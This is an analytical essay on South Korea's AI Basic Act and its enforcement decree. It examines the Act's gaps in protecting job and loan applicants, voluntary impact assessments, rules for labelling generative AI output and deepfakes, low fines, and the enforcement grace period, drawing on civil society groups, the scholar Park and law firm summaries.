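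The decree's exemptions for operators that comply with certain sector laws rest on Article 34(3), which accepts equivalent measures. They do not cover hiring or lending, so they do not affect job or loan applicants. A medical device can pass every safety test without giving anyone reasons for its output, so patients could lose protection if the law on digital medical products requires less explanation than Article 34.

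### What the groups asked for, and what they got

Chang's case for affected persons starts from how hard it is to sue. A victim has to prove that the AI caused the harm, so human rights bodies began to identify the people at risk beforehand and ask what rights they should have. She lists three:

- to know that an organisation uses AI and that it applies to them
- to hear an explanation, object to the result and take part in impact assessments
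- to refuse

She concedes that it is still unclear how one person's refusal would work in a system that handles people on a large scale.

One of her examples is a public body that used an AI hiring program. Asked why it had rejected a candidate, it said only that it had bought the program from an outside company, which had given the candidate a B. As MSIT reads it, the AI Basic Act doesn't require a better answer. The Personal Information Protection Act might, but only if the decision was fully automated.

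The December 2025 statement demanded that operators have duties to protect affected persons, which is its closest demand to Chang's list, but the final decree did not meet it. Park, writing after the decree came out, still identifies impact assessment as the only provision that protects affected persons. MSIT has a partial excuse, because Article 34(1) refers to "user protection" and changing those words by decree might have exceeded the authority delegated by the Act. But risk management is not limited to users. The decree could have required every risk plan for a hiring tool to cover risks to applicants, and the committee could still add a similar requirement under the sixth item.

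Where the user is not the person the AI directly affects, as with an employer, the guideline advises vendors to design their user protection with affected persons in mind. It also recommends that developers try to assess how well they protect those people's rights, and that they collect their opinions every three or six months. Park objects that this advice has "no statutory grounds". He is right about the user protection duty, though the advice fits risk management well enough. The guideline offers applicants more than the Act and the decree do, but an applicant cannot enforce it, and a vendor that has never met her may not know how to ask her opinion.

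The final decree also lacks the binding duty to cooperate that the groups wanted. A reseller may ask the developer for the documents it needs, but the developer need only make efforts to cooperate. Lee Geun-woo advises companies to secure the documents by contract. A large reseller can probably do that, but a startup buying from a global AI company may have to accept the terms it is offered.

It is less certain whether Korean civil society organisations got ten years of record-keeping instead of five. Lee Geun-woo's account of the final decree covers who must keep records but not for how long. The period matters because people may notice bias in a hiring tool only after years of decisions. Chang recalls that when regulators investigated Iruda, a Korean chatbot launched in 2020 and trained on private messages, they asked its developer how many of the people in the data were under 14. The company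 replied that it did not know because it had kept no record.

### Impact assessment

Article 35 is the only one of these provisions that covers people other than the user. It requires an operator only to "endeavor" to assess a high-impact product's effect on people's fundamental rights before providing it. If the operator does nothing, MSIT cannot fine it or order it to comply. The main incentive is that public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed.

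Article 35(3) delegates the content and method of assessments to the decree, so the decree could have met the groups' demands about what assessments cover and when operators repeat them. But it could not have made assessments compulsory, and these improvements would therefore apply only to companies that chose to carry out assessments.

Chang criticizes MSIT for giving the assessment work to its own agencies, although the Human Rights Commission had experience assessing public bodies. She says the draft rules listed mostly civil liberties such as privacy, along with discrimination, as the rights to assess, and left out the rights to work and to health. These omissions matter in hiring and medicine. She also argues that an assessment works only if the people it is about take part.

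Park objects that the Act makes the wrong company assess the tool's impact. A reseller that never deals with applicants has to guess how employers will use the tool, and he calls the result an imaginary assessment. He would give the duty to deployers, beginning with public bodies. From 28 February 2027, a separate law on AI in public administration will require public bodies that use AI to assess its impact. That should help people who apply for public services, but private employers will still have no such duty.

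### Park's agreement with the groups, and its limits

Park agrees with the civil society groups that the Act protects the wrong people. He compares AI regulation to environmental law, which protects everyone pollution might harm, not only the polluter's customers. His support is more persuasive because he disagrees with the groups about much else. He advised MSIT in 2021 not to copy the EU's approach, and he considers the groups partly responsible for Korea having a general AI law. MSIT also funded his research.

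His remedies are milder than theirs. He would require deployers to tell affected persons when they use AI, but would drop most duties that apply while a system is in use, such as real-time human oversight, and rely on sector laws instead. Chang also wants special laws for health and labour, but for nearly the opposite reason. She thinks MSIT, whose main job is to promote technology, will never regulate enough. She cites the EU's platform work directive, which gives workers' representatives a collective right to information about algorithms. Either plan would leave an applicant better off than she is now, but only Chang's would clearly give her a right to object.

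### The promise to revise the Act

The government has accepted part of the criticism. In February 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee and MSIT published *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national AI Action Plan, which makes 326 recommendations to ministries. According to Park, Item 34 describes the Act's regulatory provisions and proposed rules as lacking "clarity, equity, enforceability, and international consistency". It recommends that MSIT amend the Act to protect affected persons instead of users, and divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers. It also calls for lighter duties on use operators and simpler record-keeping, so the groups would not welcome all of it.

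Item 34 is not fully independent support for Park's view. He belonged to the committee's global cooperation division, and the item was based on a proposal he had helped draft for an association of AI lawyers. Still, the committee adopted the item, and MSIT set up a task force to amend the Act.

The groups had criticised the draft plan in a 41-page opinion on 4 January. In their notice about it, the 13 groups, including People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (참여연대), complained that the plan did too little to hold operators accountable and gave affected people no rights or remedies. Item 34 does not fully address that complaint. Naming affected persons as people operators must protect would be a large change, but it would not by itself let an applicant demand an explanation or claim compensation.

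None of the bills that 안 described in August 2026 would replace "user" with "affected person". On 6 November the committee's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said that ministries would follow a common direction for AI legislation, centred on the AI Basic Act (Electronic Times, *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화”*, 2026). That makes gaps in the Act more serious, because other laws may repeat them.

Ten days later, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, told the seminar where Kang spoke that the Act does not adequately address how developers and the companies running AI share responsibility, or how victims obtain redress. Jeong wanted records good enough to reconstruct an accident and a discussion of how existing liability rules and insurance should apply, but also wanted the government to study the economic and social effects of any new rule before legislating.

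Some redress may come from another law. The Korea Media and Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and online services, is preparing an AI user protection act with rights to refuse AI and to demand an explanation, according to Electronic Times' *방미통위 'AI 이용자보호법' 제정 추진* (2026). At a forum on 30 November, the lawyer Kim Ha-na proposed adding a right to see the records of one's conversations with an AI and a rule that companies must prove they were not at fault, as 서효빈 (2026) reports in *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽*. These ideas are close to Chang's list, but the commission is mainly considering chatbots and AI agents. A job applicant does not herself use the hiring tool that an employer runs her CV through, so a law for users could leave her unprotected again.

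## Labels on AI output, and the delay in penalties

Article 31 of the AI Basic Act affects far more companies than the rules on high-impact AI, because it also covers generative AI, which produces text, sound, images or video. It gives operators three duties:

- tell users in advance that a product or service runs on high-impact or generative AI
- mark generated output as the work of generative AI
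- tell or show users clearly that an AI system made any sound, image or video that is hard to distinguish from the real thing

The last duty is looser for artistic works, which can be marked in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. A realistic fake made with generative AI falls under both the second and third duties, an overlap Park calls a drafting error.

Article 31(4) leaves the methods and exceptions to the enforcement decree. MSIT therefore had a clear basis for binding rules on labels, and it used that basis for some of the rules.

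### Advance notice

Article 23 of the final decree lets an operator give advance notice on packaging, in a contract or terms of use, in a manual, on screen or at the place where it offers the service. Park doubts that such general disclosure always counts as the prior notice the Act requires. Few people read terms of use, so an operator may satisfy the decree with a sentence there that most users never see.

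The notice also goes only to the user. The user of a hiring tool is the employer, which already knows what it bought, and nobody has to tell the applicant. This part of Article 31 bears most directly on the groups' argument, because an applicant who doesn't know about the tool can hardly ask for an explanation of its score.

The decree exempts two uses of AI from notice and labelling, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). The first is use that is obvious, for instance from the product's name. The second is use only for an operator's own internal business. A lender that assesses loans with its own model might rely on the second exemption even if a court held that it was an operator.

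The November 2025 draft also provided a basis for adding exceptions to the labelling duty by ministerial notice, which the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) said was meant to keep up with technology. This is a better example of worrying delegation than most of what is in the guidelines, because a notice issued under such a power could be legally binding. MSIT could then narrow the duty without returning to the Cabinet.

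### One image, from the app to a download

Under the transparency guideline, an AI-generated picture needs no mark of its own while it stays in the app, as long as the interface carries a label, such as the service's logo. Similarly, chatbots can give a notice at the start of a conversation, and writing tools need not label each document on screen.

Once a user downloads an AI-generated picture, a logo in the app is no longer enough, and the file itself must carry a mark, according to Shin & Kim's *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026). The operator can put a visible logo on the picture or use a machine-readable mark, such as an invisible watermark or metadata (information about the file stored inside it). If it chooses a machine-readable mark, it must also tell the user at least once, in text or audio, that AI made the picture.

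The guideline treats a generated picture that people could mistake for a real one, such as a scene made to look like a news photograph, as a deepfake. The downloaded file needs a mark that people can perceive, such as a logo, and an invisible mark is not enough. A deepfake video must show its mark throughout, whereas an ordinary generated video can carry a notice at the start. If the deepfake is part of an artistic work, the operator can put the notice at a different point from the main content or use an invisible mark.

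The rules that matter at each stage come from different texts:

| Rule | Source |
|---|---|
| Operators must indicate that generative AI made the output | Act |
| The mark can be visible, or machine-readable with at least one notice | Decree |
| A label in the app is enough until the output leaves it | Guideline |
| A realistic fake needs a mark people can perceive | Guideline, based on the Act and decree |
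| A realistic fake video must show its mark throughout | Guideline |

The guideline's rule on downloads mainly helps people who see the picture later. Park notes that it moves the focus from the user, who knows she used AI, to other people who might believe the picture is real. A company could argue that its on-screen label satisfies the Act even after a download, but it would probably lose, because Article 31(2) covers the output and not only the service.

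The rule on realistic fakes is more open to dispute. Park reads the decree as allowing only marks that people can read. But in Shin & Kim's summary, the decree requires a notice or mark that users can easily check by sight, by hearing or with software. An operator could argue that an invisible mark qualifies if the operator supplies a free tool for reading it. The Act's requirement that users "clearly recognize" the fake weakens that argument, since most people will not run a tool on every picture they see. The decree would have settled the matter if it had stated the guideline's rule explicitly.

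### The notice that became binding

The decree does include one detail on machine-readable marks, a requirement that at least one visible or audible notice accompany them. According to Park, the chair of the National Assembly's science and ICT committee directed MSIT to include it.

The requirement to give a notice alongside a machine-readable mark took shape during drafting. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report by ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, said the September draft allowed invisible watermarks and several methods of notice. The report did not mention that a notice had to accompany the watermark. By 12 November, Article 22 of the draft accepted machine-readable marks only if the operator also gave guidance that people could read. The final version, Article 23(2), specifies that the notice must be given at least once and may be a text or voice message.

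MSIT was therefore able to write a practical detail about labels into binding law when a senior legislator asked for it. It now cannot waive the requirement by revising a guideline.

The notice may not protect the right person. The guideline lets the operator give it at download, so it reaches the person who asked an AI app for a picture. Friends who are forwarded the file see no notice unless their messaging app detects the invisible mark. Park sees no good reason to force the notice on people who know they are using AI. He argues that invisible marks would help others if platforms agreed on common technical specifications and built tools to detect them.

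### People who are not users

A user who crops the logo out of a fake photograph made with an AI app and posts it as news breaches no duty under the AI Basic Act, because the Act's labelling duties apply only to operators. The app's operator has also complied if it marked the file the user downloaded.

MSIT applies the same reasoning to people who publish for a living. Shin & Kim gives the examples of a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora and a film company that uses AI-generated effects. Both count as users, so neither has to label its work. A streaming platform that shows the film has no labelling duty either. The firm adds that there is no legal basis for penalising a non-operator who removes a mark. Separate criminal laws punish some fakes, including sexual ones, but don't require people to label the rest.

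Park considers this the most important gap in the labelling rules, because end users make most deepfakes. Under the EU's AI Act, providers must add machine-readable marks and deployers must disclose deepfakes. The Act does not cover people acting in a purely personal capacity, so the woman might have no duty there either. The difference matters more for an advertiser or a political consultancy, which would have to disclose a deepfake in the EU but counts as a user in Korea.

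A bill to amend the Network Act, Korea's law on online services, might narrow the gap. Shin & Kim's Korean newsletter describes the bill as requiring people who post material to label it, while the English version refers to publishers of advertisements. A duty limited to advertisements would not cover most of the fakes Park has in mind.

The civil society groups said little about any of this in 2025. None of the eight points in their December statement concerns labelling, nor do any of the demands that MLex summarised in April and June. Their general argument still applies, because people who believe a fake or whose faces appear in one are affected without being users. But a label would do little to help a woman in a sexual deepfake, because the picture harms her even when everyone knows it is false.

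### Objections from industry, and the bills

ITIF makes a similar point in arguing against mandatory labels. It says labels don't address the harms that worry legislators, such as disinformation, intellectual property violations and malicious deepfakes, and it would replace them with rules aimed at each harm. It also argues that people can easily remove the marks, and that Koreans will still see unmarked material on foreign platforms. Koreans who come to expect labels may then trust an unlabelled fake more than they should.

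The last argument is the most persuasive, because the people most likely to deceive others have no duty to keep the marks. But ITIF's alternative has some of the same weaknesses. ITIF wants the government to promote voluntary standards for metadata that records where a file came from and how people have changed it, for both human work and AI output. Cryptography makes such records hard to forge, but people can still remove them, for instance by taking a screenshot. The standards would help mainly if so much genuine material carried the records that people became suspicious of files without them.

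Companies are also struggling with the rules. By late September 2026, 212 of the 461 online enquiries to MSIT's support desk (46%) were about transparency. Electronic Times reported complaints that invisible watermarks are hard to use because operators must still give a separate notice. Many companies offer generative AI and few have high-impact systems, so the high number of transparency enquiries doesn't by itself show that the rules are bad.

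A legal source told the paper that the guideline causes confusion by distinguishing visible from invisible marks, which the Act does not do. But the decree makes the same distinction, so changing the guideline would not free companies from the extra notice. The source also wanted the duty to fall on the companies that develop AI models, because they have the technical means to add invisible marks.

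Two of the bills that 안 described in August 2026 would change the labelling duty:

- Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party and 16 other legislators would exempt simple editing aids, such as colour correction and the generation of backgrounds.
- Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party would have developers add machine-readable marks and service operators add marks that people can recognise.

Exempting colour correction seems sensible, and BSA had already asked MSIT in October 2025 to exempt minor modifications. Exempting background changes is riskier, because a new background can place a politician at a meeting he never attended, the kind of fake that most needs a label. The exemption would be safer if it did not apply to realistic fakes.

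Ahn's bill is more promising for people who see the output later. The decree now lets an operator choose between a visible and an invisible mark for ordinary output, whereas under Ahn's bill a file might carry both. The bill would also give the technical work to the company able to do it, but it would not apply to users who crop out the logo.

### Fines and investigations

MSIT can fine a company up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for three breaches listed in Article 43(1). Bae, Kim & Lee describes them as failing to give advance notice, failing to appoint a representative in Korea (required of large foreign operators), and disobeying a corrective order.

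If a company fails to mark its output, MSIT must first order it to correct the breach, and can fine it only if it ignores the order. The same goes for the duties on high-impact AI. This is odd, because a company that forgets to mention AI in its terms of use risks an immediate fine, while one that releases unmarked deepfakes can correct the breach before being fined.

Korea's maximum fine is low for a global AI company. The EU can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching its transparency rules. Large companies in Korea have more to fear from MSIT's power to order them to suspend a service than from the fine.

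MSIT needs to establish what happened before it issues an order. The Korean civil society organisations had objected that the draft decree let the ministry decline some investigations, and that the Act gave it no authority to do so. Moving more rules from guidelines into the decree would not address that complaint.

MSIT could fairly reply that every regulator chooses its cases, and that gathering evidence it already has would waste time. The exception for complaints made for improper purposes is harder to defend, because it requires officials to judge a complainant's motives, and a complaint made out of a grudge can still be accurate. A rejected job applicant also has few other ways to get the ministry involved.

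ITIF wanted the decree to restrict investigators further, so that they could demand only the data they strictly needed to check compliance. That would protect companies' confidential information without giving MSIT a reason to ignore a complaint.

### The grace period

For now, few companies face any of these penalties. In November 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT announced a grace period of at least one year for fines and said it was still collecting opinions on how to run it. By the time the Act took effect, the grace period also covered investigations and corrective orders, according to Shin & Kim. This was a much larger concession, because a corrective order would have made a company add the missing label even without a fine.

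MSIT will still investigate in very exceptional circumstances, such as loss of life or human rights violations. Serious discrimination by a hiring tool might qualify, but the ministry decides what counts as exceptional.

Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* lists the delay in penalties among the draft's main points of contention. There was a good case for some delay, which ITIF had also requested. Companies received the final decree one day before they had to comply, and the national AI Action Plan, in Park's translation, acknowledged that developers should have had enough time to invest in safety. But MSIT was responsible for that timetable, and a grace period for fines alone would have given companies time to adapt while still letting the ministry order them to correct breaches.

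The duties have applied since 22 January 2026, so a company that ignores them is breaking the law even if MSIT takes no action. The grace period is MSIT's own enforcement policy. MSIT promised "at least" a year, so it can extend the period without asking the National Assembly to change the Act.
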